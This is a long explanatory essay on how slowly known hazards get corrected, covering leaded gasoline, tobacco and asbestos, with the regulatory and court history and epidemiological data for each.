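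Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, established that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old by measuring lead in minerals. To do so, he had to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he found so much of it that he began to study where it came from. He measured lead in ancient mummies, in tuna from the deep Pacific and in Greenland ice, whose layers he could date. He and his colleagues concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. In a 1965 paper, he proposed calling modern levels "typical" and keeping the word "natural" for levels before human contamination.

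The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper. He considered it naive but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson said that representatives of Ethyl visited him and offered research money in the hope of favorable results. After he refused, the Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute ended its own.

Some of the delay was technical. Mielke notes that before the 1940s nobody could measure small enough quantities of lead to understand the additive's effects, and a later study, *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, dates wide access to such measurements to the late 1960s and early 1970s. This is the best evidence in the case that time itself helped. The mass spectrometer, which Patterson used, came out of the atomic bomb project, and scientists would have had it even without leaded gasoline. But better instruments do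 not explain why it was a geologist who corrected Kehoe's error. Henderson and Edsall needed no mass spectrometer to object in 1925 that the men in a lead plant were a poor comparison group.

Meanwhile leaded gasoline became entrenched. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American gasoline contained Ethyl's additive. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticizing it, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe to the health of" motorists and the public. Ethyl also refused to supply dealers who used alcohol in other fuels, until it lost an antitrust case in 1940. In government engine tests in 1933, a 20% alcohol blend had performed almost exactly as well as leaded gasoline, but the results remained unpublished.

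### How the lead came out

At Senate hearings in 1966, Patterson accused the Public Health Service of treating the industry's activities as science. Kehoe testified that the evidence of safety was better than ever. Congress then passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work at about the same time. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), two of the agency's first employees, write in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* that before 1970 no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards. Cumming had described the same gap in 1925.

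The act also gave General Motors a reason to want lead-free gasoline. The company had introduced leaded gasoline but sold its interest in Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the company now needed lead-free fuel, and the EPA required filling stations to offer it for the new cars.

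Catalytic converters would eventually have ended the use of leaded gasoline as old cars wore out. Bridbord and Hanson wanted a separate health regulation, partly to speed this up and partly in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. The regulation nearly failed because few published studies supported it, and many public health specialists believed that children were getting their lead from old paint and feared that a campaign against gasoline would take money and attention from that problem. The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, depended on a numerical link between lead in air and lead in blood that the data could not firmly establish. A revised version in January 1973 relied more on evidence that children swallowed lead in the dust and dirt near roads.

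Then the Arab oil embargo began. Refiners needed more crude oil to make gasoline of the same quality without lead, and senior officials told the two men that removing lead was politically impossible. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had meanwhile gone to court. On October 28, 1973, a federal appeals court gave the EPA thirty days to decide. The agency issued its regulation on December 6, aiming to cut lead emissions by 60–65% between 1971 and 1980. The court's deadline, even tighter than the one that had limited what scientists could find out in 1925, forced officials to act on what they already knew.

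Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that lead in the air had not poisoned anyone. They won at first, but in 1976 the appeals court upheld the regulation in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*. It ruled that action under the Clean Air Act should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm", and that the EPA could consider lead from paint, food and other sources when judging the danger of additional lead from gasoline. The companies appealed to the Supreme Court without success. Henderson's 1925 position had now partly become law. The government still had to make a case against the product, but it no longer had to wait for proof of injury.

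The remaining lead took another decade to remove. Minnesota's legislature tried to ban leaded gasoline in the 1980s, but federal law did not allow a state to do so. The federal authority that was missing in 1925 now prevented a faster correction. The legislature petitioned Congress instead, and after a hearing in 1984 the EPA adopted a rapid phase-down that took effect on January 1, 1986.

### What happened to people's blood

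During the phase-down, the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by 50% between 1976 and 1980, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. This was evidence against industry's longstanding claim that lead in the air contributed almost nothing to the lead in people's bodies. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average fell by more than 90% between 1976 and 1995. The share of American children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood fell from nearly 80% in the late 1970s to less than 5% by the early 1990s.

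Other changes also lowered blood lead, including the end of lead in household paint and plumbing supplies. Angrand and colleagues therefore looked at many countries that removed lead from gasoline at different times. They added 38 studies to an earlier review of 17, and compared repeated blood tests in the same population with gasoline's lead content in those years. Blood lead usually fell as gasoline lead fell. There were exceptions, such as Christchurch, New Zealand, where blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 although the gasoline had not changed. The overall pattern still indicates that gasoline was a major source of blood lead in most places.

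Herbert Needleman, a physician and co-author of the Needleman and Gee history, provided influential evidence that this lead harmed children. Blood tests show recent exposure, so he collected milk teeth, which store lead for years, from more than 2,000 children. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQ scores. The history puts the average loss at five points.

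A five-point loss in IQ, which industry representatives dismissed as small, has a large effect at the extremes of a population, even if it may be small for one child. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so on a normal curve about 2.3% of people score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If the average falls to 95, about 4.8% score below 70 and about 1% score above 130. This calculation assumes that everyone loses the same five points, which is not true of real populations.

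Lead also raises blood pressure and damages the kidneys. Angrand and colleagues write that leaded gasoline caused premature deaths from heart and kidney disease in millions of adults worldwide. Their review measured changes in blood lead but did not count deaths.

*Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (Cerling, Fernandez and Smith, 2026) covers a longer period, using 47 hair samples from residents of the Salt Lake City region that date from 1916 to 2024. Many were locks of childhood hair that families had kept.

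| Period | Average lead in hair (parts per million) |
|---|---|
| 1916–1959 | 43.0 |
| 1960s | 60.5 |
| 1970s | 49.7 |
| 1980s | 14.9 |
| 1990s | 9.6 |
| 2000s | 2.3 |
| 2010s | 1.4 |
| 2020–2024 | 0.5 |

The decline is roughly a hundredfold, but gasoline is not the only explanation. The valley also had two large lead smelters, which had closed by 1972. The steepest drop came in the 1980s, after the smelters had closed and while lead was being phased out of gasoline, so gasoline probably accounts for much of it. The sample is small, with fewer than eleven people in each period before 2020.

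Other countries acted later. Algeria, the last to sell leaded gasoline for road vehicles, stopped in 2021, 99 years after the additive's introduction. Small piston-engine aircraft and some racing cars still used leaded fuel when Angrand and colleagues published their review in 2022. Lead that cars emitted decades ago remains in city soil. Mielke found that lead fell in New Orleans soil and in children's blood after Hurricane Katrina covered parts of the city with cleaner sediment in 2005.

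### Where the five steps failed

The correction lag is best counted from Henderson's speech of April 1925, which *The New York Times* reported, because Clark's 1922 warning was a private letter. The lag was 55 years if the sharp fall in blood lead by 1980 counts as the correction, or about 61 years if the rapid phase-down of 1986 does.

| Step | What went wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No public research followed the 1926 study, and early instruments were too crude | 1926 to about 1970 |
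| Attribution | Kehoe's comparisons made contamination look natural; later, many experts blamed paint | 1925 to the late 1970s |
| Motive | The companies that could have stopped selling the additive profited from it | 1926 to 1970 |
| Authority | No federal agency could restrict the fuel, and companies then challenged the EPA's power to do so | 1925 to 1976 |
| Removal | The EPA reduced the lead in stages while older cars remained in use | 1973 to 1986 |

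The lack of authority would have mattered even if the other steps had gone well. If the committee had found clear evidence of harm in 1926, Cumming could only have published it and hoped that Ethyl or the states would act. They might have, since Ethyl had already stopped sales once under pressure from newspapers and local bans, which shows that a strong enough motive can make up for missing legal power. But publicity fades, and a company that stops voluntarily can start again.

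At a dinner in the 1970s, Needleman asked a DuPont representative why the company had not developed a safer additive. By his account, the man replied that DuPont's economists expected gasoline sales to level off, so $100 million of research would not pay. This is one person's memory of a conversation after a good deal of wine, but it fits the company's conduct and suggests that the science mattered little to some of the people involved. Researchers also had reasons to avoid the subject. Needleman (2008) writes in *The Case of Deborah Rice* that toxicologists who find harm in a valuable product increasingly face public attacks and accusations of misconduct.

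New Zealand took more than two decades to remove lead from its gasoline, even though others had already done much of the work of detecting the harm. In *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline for controlling other environmental pollutants*, Wilson and Horrocks (2008) studied why. In 1974, when New Zealand's gasoline contained more lead than any other country's, an official advisory council called for a reduction. American regulators had already acted, but New Zealand's Ministry of Energy wanted a national survey of blood lead first, no single agency was responsible, and the supplier of the additive lobbied against change.

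In 1980 New Zealand's health minister told parliament that children living beside an Auckland motorway had no more lead in their blood than children elsewhere. But two of the comparison groups lived among old lead-painted houses and near a battery factory. His advisers had overlooked the significantly lower levels in a third group, who lived on a new estate built on former farmland. New Zealand ended sales of leaded gasoline in 1996.

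## Tobacco: when the cause was known and little was done

Experts disputed the harm from leaded gasoline until the 1970s, but researchers established the main harm from cigarettes much earlier. Five studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1964 an official American committee concluded that smoking causes the disease in men. Yet the average American smoked more in the early 1960s than in 1950, and the share of adults who smoke did not fall to half its mid-1960s level until about 2004.

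### The studies of 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, looked for the cause in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). Both smoked. According to *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005), they at first suspected road tar and car exhaust more than cigarettes.

They carried out a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 patients of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only 2 had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. In percentages (0.3% and 4.2%) the difference looks small, because nearly all the men smoked. The odds show it better. There were 647 smokers to 2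 non-smokers among the men with lung cancer and 622 to 27 among the others, so the ratio of the odds is

(647 / 2) / (622 / 27) = 14.

For a rare disease, this ratio is close to the relative risk, so smokers were about 14 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. Thun notes that researchers in 1950 did not yet know they could interpret such data this way.

Doll and Hill also checked whether the interviewers' expectations had influenced the answers. The interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 patients had lung cancer. If they had been exaggerating the smoking of patients they thought had the disease, they would have recorded these 209 as heavy smokers too, but the recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer. The disease could not have caused the habit, because the patients had always started smoking before they fell ill. Doll and Hill concluded that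 smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer. They were puzzled that patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not.

Ernst Wynder, an American medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon who smoked heavily, had published a similar study a few months earlier. Only 1.3% of their 605 male patients with the main types of lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of hospital patients of the same ages. About half of the cancer patients smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19% of the other patients.

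Many doctors resisted these results, partly because most of them smoked. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, raised a serious objection, suggesting that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that if smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers and smoking was harmless, such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to, and nobody had found anything like that.

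By then researchers had also followed large groups of healthy people to see who died. The Surgeon General's advisory committee combined seven such studies, covering more than 1.1 million men, in its 1964 report, *Smoking and Health*. Lung cancer had killed 1,833 of the cigarette smokers, compared with about 170 expected at non-smokers' death rates. The tobacco companies had been free to reject proposed members of the committee. The committee called smoking a hazard that warranted "appropriate remedial action", but did not specify what action.

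### Why the deaths came a generation later

Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and visible injury. For lung cancer it is usually several decades, because lung cells become cancerous only after accumulating several kinds of damage. Doll and Hill found that risk rose roughly in proportion to the number of cigarettes smoked each day. Doll and Richard Peto later showed that the number of years of smoking matters much more, with risk rising with about the fourth or fifth power of that number. Someone who has smoked for 40 years therefore has at least 2⁴, or 16, times the yearly risk of someone who has smoked the same amount each day for 20.

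*Smoking and Health* includes figures that show the delay in the United States.

| Year | Cigarettes smoked per person aged 15 and over | Deaths from lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 138 | not given |
| 1930 | 1,365 | fewer than 3,000 |
| 1950 | 3,322 | 18,000 |
| 1961–1962 | 3,986 | 41,000 |

Better diagnosis and a larger, older population explain part of the increase in deaths. Even so, anyone judging cigarettes by lung cancer deaths in 1930 would have seen a rare disease, although consumption had already grown tenfold. American consumption per adult peaked in the early 1960s, but the lung cancer death rate among men kept rising until about 1990.

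The long delay between smoking and lung cancer is a good reason to let a product like cigarettes spread slowly. The disease appears decades after a person starts smoking, however many other people smoke. Researchers also don't need many cases to see the link. In 1939 a German physician, Franz Müller, found it in 86 male patients. If cigarettes had spread at half the speed, doctors could still have studied the early smokers, and far fewer people would have been addicted when the results came in. But consumption per person rose by another fifth in the eleven years after 1950, even though the results were public by then.

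### What the companies did with the time

In December 1953, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that Hill persuaded them that supporting science would be better than shunning it. On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said they believed their products were not injurious, accepted an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility, and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

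As with lead, the manufacturers now paid for much of the research on their own product. The committee gave grants to respected scientists. Much of their work was sound, but a good deal of it concerned the general biology of cancer and could not settle whether cigarettes were to blame. Company spokesmen could then point to continuing research as a reason to wait. They only had to convince people that the question was still open, not that smoking was safe. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product". Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive quoted in *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (2026), describes tobacco as two industries, one selling cigarettes and the other working full time to spread doubt about the criticism.

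The public learned the details much later. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to a researcher in California, and scholars began publishing studies of them the next year. Legal settlements in 1998 and a federal racketeering judgment in 2006 required the companies to release millions more pages, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*. One document shows how withholding evidence can distort attribution. In July 1963, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote that nicotine was an addictive drug and that the company was in the business of selling it. Six months later, the Surgeon General's committee, which had not seen the company's research, classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction.

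*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) cites a 1989 planning paper from a large British company as evidence that tobacco firms knew their voluntary codes on labels and marketing were ineffective. The firms supported the codes partly to prevent binding rules.

It is difficult to say how many years all this added. The papers are strong evidence of what the companies intended, but many smokers would have continued anyway because they were addicted.

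### Forty-five years without a regulator

In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, tried to require a warning on packs and in advertisements that smoking could cause death. Congress replaced the proposed rule with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" on packs but not in advertisements. The act prohibited federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other health statement on the pack, and blocked the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969. The label also helped the companies in court, where they argued that smokers had known the risk.

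In the 1970s Congress deliberately left tobacco out of the laws on consumer product safety and toxic substances. This meant that no federal agency could regulate the product itself, although Congress could have acted at any time and states could tax cigarettes or restrict smoking in public places.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. The law defines drugs and medical devices partly as products intended to affect the structure or function of the body. The agency argued that this definition covered nicotine and cigarettes, relying in part on evidence that companies adjusted nicotine levels to keep people smoking. It issued rules against selling cigarettes to minors and marketing that appealed to them.

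The companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that tobacco was perhaps the greatest single threat to public health in the country. But she reasoned that the FDA must keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market and had found cigarettes unsafe, so if it had jurisdiction over them, it would have to ban them. Since 1965 Congress had passed six tobacco laws, all assuming that cigarettes would remain on sale, while the FDA repeatedly told it that the agency had no jurisdiction over cigarettes. O'Connor concluded that Congress could not have meant to give the FDA authority that would lead to a ban.

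Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the minority, replied that nicotine plainly fitted the definition. He also thought the law did not require a ban, because the FDA could reasonably decide that suddenly cutting off millions of addicted people would be more dangerous than regulating what they smoked. The majority had in effect treated the severity of the harm as a reason to deny the FDA the power to reduce it.

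Congress finally gave the FDA authority in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. The agency can set standards for ingredients, restrict marketing and review new products. It cannot ban cigarettes as a class, reduce their nicotine to zero, require a prescription or raise the minimum age for buying them. (Congress itself raised the age from 18 to 21 in 2019.)

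The act also shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers, but only for new products, which they must show are "appropriate for the protection of the public health" to sell. Products on sale by February 15, 2007, are exempt, so the most popular cigarettes never had to meet this standard and almost certainly would not.

### What lowered smoking

In the mid-1960s, 42% of American adults smoked. ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) reports that the share fell below 10% for the first time in 2024 and reached 9% in 2025, and credits taxes and price increases, smoking bans, public education and changing social norms. Their effects overlap, but researchers have estimated several separately.

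Price has the best-documented effect. In rich countries, a 10% increase in cigarette prices reduces consumption by about 4%, and roughly half of that reduction comes from people who quit or never start. If the same relationship holds for larger increases, doubling the price would reduce consumption by about a quarter (2^−0.4 = 0.76).

Smoke-free laws were meant to protect other people from smoke, but they also affect smokers. In 2002 Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz combined 26 studies of workplaces that had banned smoking completely. The share of employees who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower, and those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day. Workplaces that choose to ban smoking may differ from others in ways that explain part of this difference.

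Limits on advertising work when they leave companies few other ways to advertise. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries and estimated in 2000 that comprehensive bans reduce consumption by about 6%, while partial bans do little, because companies move their spending to whatever remains legal. The American ban on television and radio advertising, which began in 1971, may even have increased smoking. Since 1967, the government had required broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials to give free time to anti-smoking messages, and most of these disappeared along with the commercials. Consumption per adult had fallen from 1968 to 1970 but rose in each of the next three years.

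Lawsuits achieved little for four decades, because juries tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke. In the 1990s the states sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers, so the companies could no longer argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. In November 1998, 46 states and the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and dissolve the research organization that had grown out of the Frank Statement. They immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, or about a fifth. By the estimate above, this alone should have reduced consumption by 7 or 8%.

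The agreement did not require the states to spend the money on preventing smoking. New York receives more than $1 billion a year from the settlement and tobacco taxes, but the American Lung Association gave it a failing grade for prevention (Colangelo, 2026, *Amid federal anti-tobacco cuts, NYS gets 'F' for prevention programs*).

### How much information achieved

Someone could fairly reply that time and information did reduce smoking. According to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005), 80% of British men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30% did by 2005. *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort* attributes much of the decline in Britain and elsewhere to Doll's early findings. Many people quit because of what they had read, and voters would hardly have accepted high taxes and smoking bans without the evidence.

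Knowledge of the harm reduced smoking, but slowly and unevenly. In 2021 about 3% of Americans with a graduate degree smoked, compared with about 30% of those whose highest qualification was a high school equivalency certificate, though both groups had had decades to hear the warnings. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented 8 million early deaths in the United States since 1964, while smoking had still caused 17.7 million. By that estimate, everything people did with the knowledge in those years, including the taxes and the lawsuits, prevented less than a third of the early deaths that smoking would otherwise have caused.

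The American correction lag for tobacco was about 54 years, close to the lag for leaded gasoline, if correction means halving the share of adults who smoke. Scientists persuaded the government of the cause in only the first fourteen of those years.

### Reversals and new bans in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration sent layoff notices to thousands of federal health workers, including staff of the Office on Smoking and Health at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The office tracked smoking trends, supported telephone lines for people trying to quit and ran a national advertising campaign. Congress still allocated $246 million to it for 2026, but ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026) reports that it has no working staff. Some of its employees are on paid leave while courts consider the layoffs. Smoking kept falling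 in 2025, so the damage has not appeared in national figures, but the country has lost experts who would notice a reversal.

The administration also withdrew a proposed ban on menthol cigarettes in January 2025. In May 2026 the FDA posted guidelines that let companies launch some nicotine products before regulators fully vet them, which weakens the burden of proof in the 2009 act. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that some officials who enforce the rules learned of the change only the night before.

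The same month, the FDA authorized fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for the first time. In the manufacturer's study, smokers who tried its products were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes. But *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the mango and blueberry flavors did not work significantly better than a tobacco-flavored one. The agency had previously wanted evidence of an extra benefit for adults, because sweet flavors attract children. It waived this requirement because users must unlock the device, which it thought would deter young people.

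In August a federal appeals court added to the pressure on the FDA by ruling that its repeated refusals of flavored e-cigarettes amounted to a rule made without the required public comment (Law360, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). In September the FDA (2026) announced a review of its whole approval process for new tobacco products.

Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) argues that faster approval of e-cigarettes could reduce harm, because the FDA has a huge backlog and routinely misses its legal deadline. E-cigarettes are much less dangerous than cigarettes, which the 2009 act leaves on sale. Whether easier approval improves health depends on how many smokers switch and how many young people start using nicotine who otherwise would not have.

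Britain is moving in the other direction. Its Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026 (Partridge, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026). From January 1, 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, at any age (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*, 2024, updated 2026). In 2025, 9.8% of British adults smoked (Clearing the Air, *UK smoking falls below one in 10*). The law lets these smokers keep buying cigarettes, and because lung cancer takes decades to develop, most of any reduction in it will come after 2059, when the first people the law covers turn 50. New Zealand passed a ban with the same birth date in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024, before it had prevented any sales.

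## Asbestos and other known hazards that regulators lacked the power to stop

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and manufacturers used it in insulation, cement, brake linings and many other products. People who inhale its fibers can develop asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. A British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898, but the United States did not ban the remaining commercial uses until 2024.

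For much of that time the country had a mandate gap, meaning that a harm was known but regulators had no usable legal power to stop it. Congress had withheld that power over cigarettes. It granted power over asbestos in 1976, but a court later interpreted the law so strictly that officials stopped trying to use it.

### From the first warning to proof of cancer

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among the dusty trades that plainly endangered workers' health. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. In 1906 a London physician, Montague Murray, told an official committee about a patient who had died of scarred lungs, the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray believed that factories had since become less dusty. Officials did not survey the factories to check this until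 the late 1920s.

Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, an engineering inspector, published that survey in 1930. Merewether had examined 363 asbestos workers and found scarring in 95 of them.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with scarred lungs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 (26%) |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 (32%) |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 (81%) |

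A survey of only recent recruits to the asbestos factories would have found no harm, and the 1925 study of leaded gasoline had the same weakness. The figures for asbestos workers probably understate the harm, because those who had died or become too ill to work were no longer in the factories. Britain introduced rules on ventilation and medical examinations in 1931, but they covered only parts of asbestos manufacturing and left out the men who installed asbestos in ships and buildings.

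Irving Selikoff, a physician in New York, studied insulation workers in the 1960s using their union's records, so he did not need the manufacturers' cooperation. Of 632 men who had joined the union before 1943, 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining by the end of 1962, compared with 6.6 expected. Richard Doll had already found a similar excess in a British asbestos factory in 1955. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, dates a broad scientific consensus on the cancer risk to the 1960s and gives a low estimate of about 300,000 American asbestos deaths in the twentieth century. American asbestos consumption kept rising until the early 1970s.

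### The ban of 1989

When Selikoff published his results in 1964, no federal agency had general authority over workplace safety. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, and the new agency limited asbestos dust at work the following year. But it could not protect people exposed to asbestos elsewhere, such as drivers who changed their own brakes.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which was meant to deal with chemicals more generally, required the EPA to review new chemicals before companies sold them. Chemicals already in use, including asbestos, could stay on the market without safety testing unless the agency found that they posed an "unreasonable risk". The burden of proof therefore depended on whether a product had reached the market by 1976.

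The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because hardly anyone doubted the danger. It announced its plans in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 ordered companies to phase out almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less. Manufacturers challenged the ban in court.

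### The "least burdensome" test

The act told the EPA to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". In the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court based in New Orleans explained what this meant for an agency that wanted a ban:

1. Show that the product poses an unreasonable risk, weighing the severity and likelihood of injury against the harm that regulation does to manufacturers and consumers.
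2. Decide what level of risk, above zero, is acceptable.
3. Take the mildest measure in the act, such as a warning label, and calculate its costs and the lives it would save.
4. If too much risk remains, repeat the calculation for the next measure, and so on up the scale.
5. Impose a ban only if every milder measure falls short, after considering any credible evidence that the substitutes are dangerous too.

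The agency had to support its case with "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than courts usually apply to regulations. It also had to justify the ban for each type of product. With ten products and six milder measures, for example, officials would have to make 60 estimates before they could ban anything, and a manufacturer could dispute each one in court.

The EPA had compared a total ban only with the option of no further regulation. Its five alternatives were all bans with different dates, because it believed that no level of exposure was safe. The judges said that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

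The judges also found that the EPA had calculated the benefits poorly. The agency had counted lives saved only up to 2000 and treated the rest as an unquantifiable benefit, although a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk thirty years after that. The judges also wanted it to discount each death from the date of injury instead of the date of exposure, which gives a death less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, preventing a death 30 years from now counts 0.41 times as much as preventing one today (1 / 1.03³⁰). The long latency of asbestos disease, which had already delayed the evidence of harm, therefore also reduced the calculated benefit of preventing it.

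Some parts of the ban were poor value by the EPA's own figures. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128–227 million, or $43–76 million per life. But brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three quarters of the lives the ban would save, at a far lower cost. The judges called the ban on asbestos brakes in new cars apparently reasonable, since most new cars no longer used them. They said they might have upheld it if the agency had properly considered the milder measures.

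The ruling left in place only bans on new uses and on a few products that companies had already stopped selling. According to Rothschild, the EPA did not reissue the rule and never again tried to ban an existing chemical under the original act.

Rothschild, a legal historian who examined the EPA's archives, blames the government itself for much of the failure, which is usually explained by the act demanding too much. The White House budget office spent years disputing whether the EPA or OSHA should deal with asbestos, and the EPA refused to quantify many of the benefits of a ban although it had enough information to do so. With those numbers, she argues, it could have shown that the ban was worth its cost. Her account is a good reason to doubt that the cost test alone made a ban impossible. But the agency would still have had to evaluate the milder measures, and after ten years of work and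 a 45,000-page record, its officials had little reason to expect that they could ban a less notorious chemical.

### The 2016 reform and the 2024 rule

Congress amended the act in 2016. The EPA must now decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must regulate it enough to remove that risk. The agency still considers costs when choosing how to do this, but the amendment removed the "least burdensome" requirement.

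Manufacturers also wanted a new law, because they preferred one national standard to the more than 1,100 measures that states had passed on chemical hazards. To win Republican votes, Democrats agreed to let federal law override more state rules. A state can therefore lose its power to act, as Minnesota found when it tried to ban leaded gasoline.

The EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still used commercially in the United States. By then American consumption of raw asbestos was less than 0.1% of its peak. Only eight chemical plants still used the raw mineral, in filters for making chlorine, and some of them have until 2036 to replace it. The EPA valued preventing the cancer cases it could quantify at only $3,000–6,000 a year. Converting the plants would cost about $3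 billion, although the agency expected their owners to convert them eventually anyway. With these figures, the ban would have been very hard to defend under the 1991 test.

American asbestos consumption had already fallen by roughly nine tenths when the EPA issued its 1989 rule. By then OSHA had tightened its dust limits, and workers had begun to win lawsuits. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for an insulator whose suppliers had not warned him of the danger. Thousands of similar claims followed, and the country's largest asbestos company filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The lag from Deane's warning was about 90 years if the fall in consumption counts as the correction, and 126 years if the 2024 rule does. Asbestos installed decades ago is still in many buildings.

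The new rule has survived so far. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the EPA began to reconsider it in 2025 but gave up that July. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on November 19, the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the 1989 ban, dismissed every challenge to the new one. The court ruled that the challengers had not shown that the rule injured them, and it expressed no view on whether the ban was lawful. The chemical industry's associations had not properly documented which companies belonged to them, and the steelworkers' union, which wanted stronger protection, had described thousands of exposed workers without naming any.

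The reformed power still seems hard to use. In September 2026 the same court struck down the EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, reports that the judges found errors of law and too little evidence. The 2016 reform had kept the requirement for substantial evidence. In August, by contrast, a court in Washington let the EPA list two industrial chemicals as hazardous under the law on cleaning up contaminated sites. Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, traces that decision to the 1976 ruling on leaded gasoline. The EPA may thus act on uncertain evidence under one law and fail under another. The Senate is considering further changes to the Toxic Substances Control Act, and more than 30 scientists and health advocates have urged it not to weaken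 the law (SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026)).

### Four kinds of mandate gap

Mandate gaps differ in what is missing.

- **No agency covers the harm.** This was the position of Selikoff's insulators in 1964, and of everyone who breathed leaded exhaust before 1970.
- **The law excludes the product.** The Toxic Substances Control Act does not cover cosmetics. When federal tests found asbestos in Johnson & Johnson's baby powder in 2019, the EPA had no authority over it, and the FDA could not order a recall. The company recalled the powder voluntarily. Cigarettes fell into a similar gap until 2009.
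- **The power is too demanding to use.** The EPA's authority over asbestos between 1991 and 2016 is the example.
- **A legislature takes the power away.** Congress did this with over-the-counter derivatives in 2000.

### Over-the-counter derivatives

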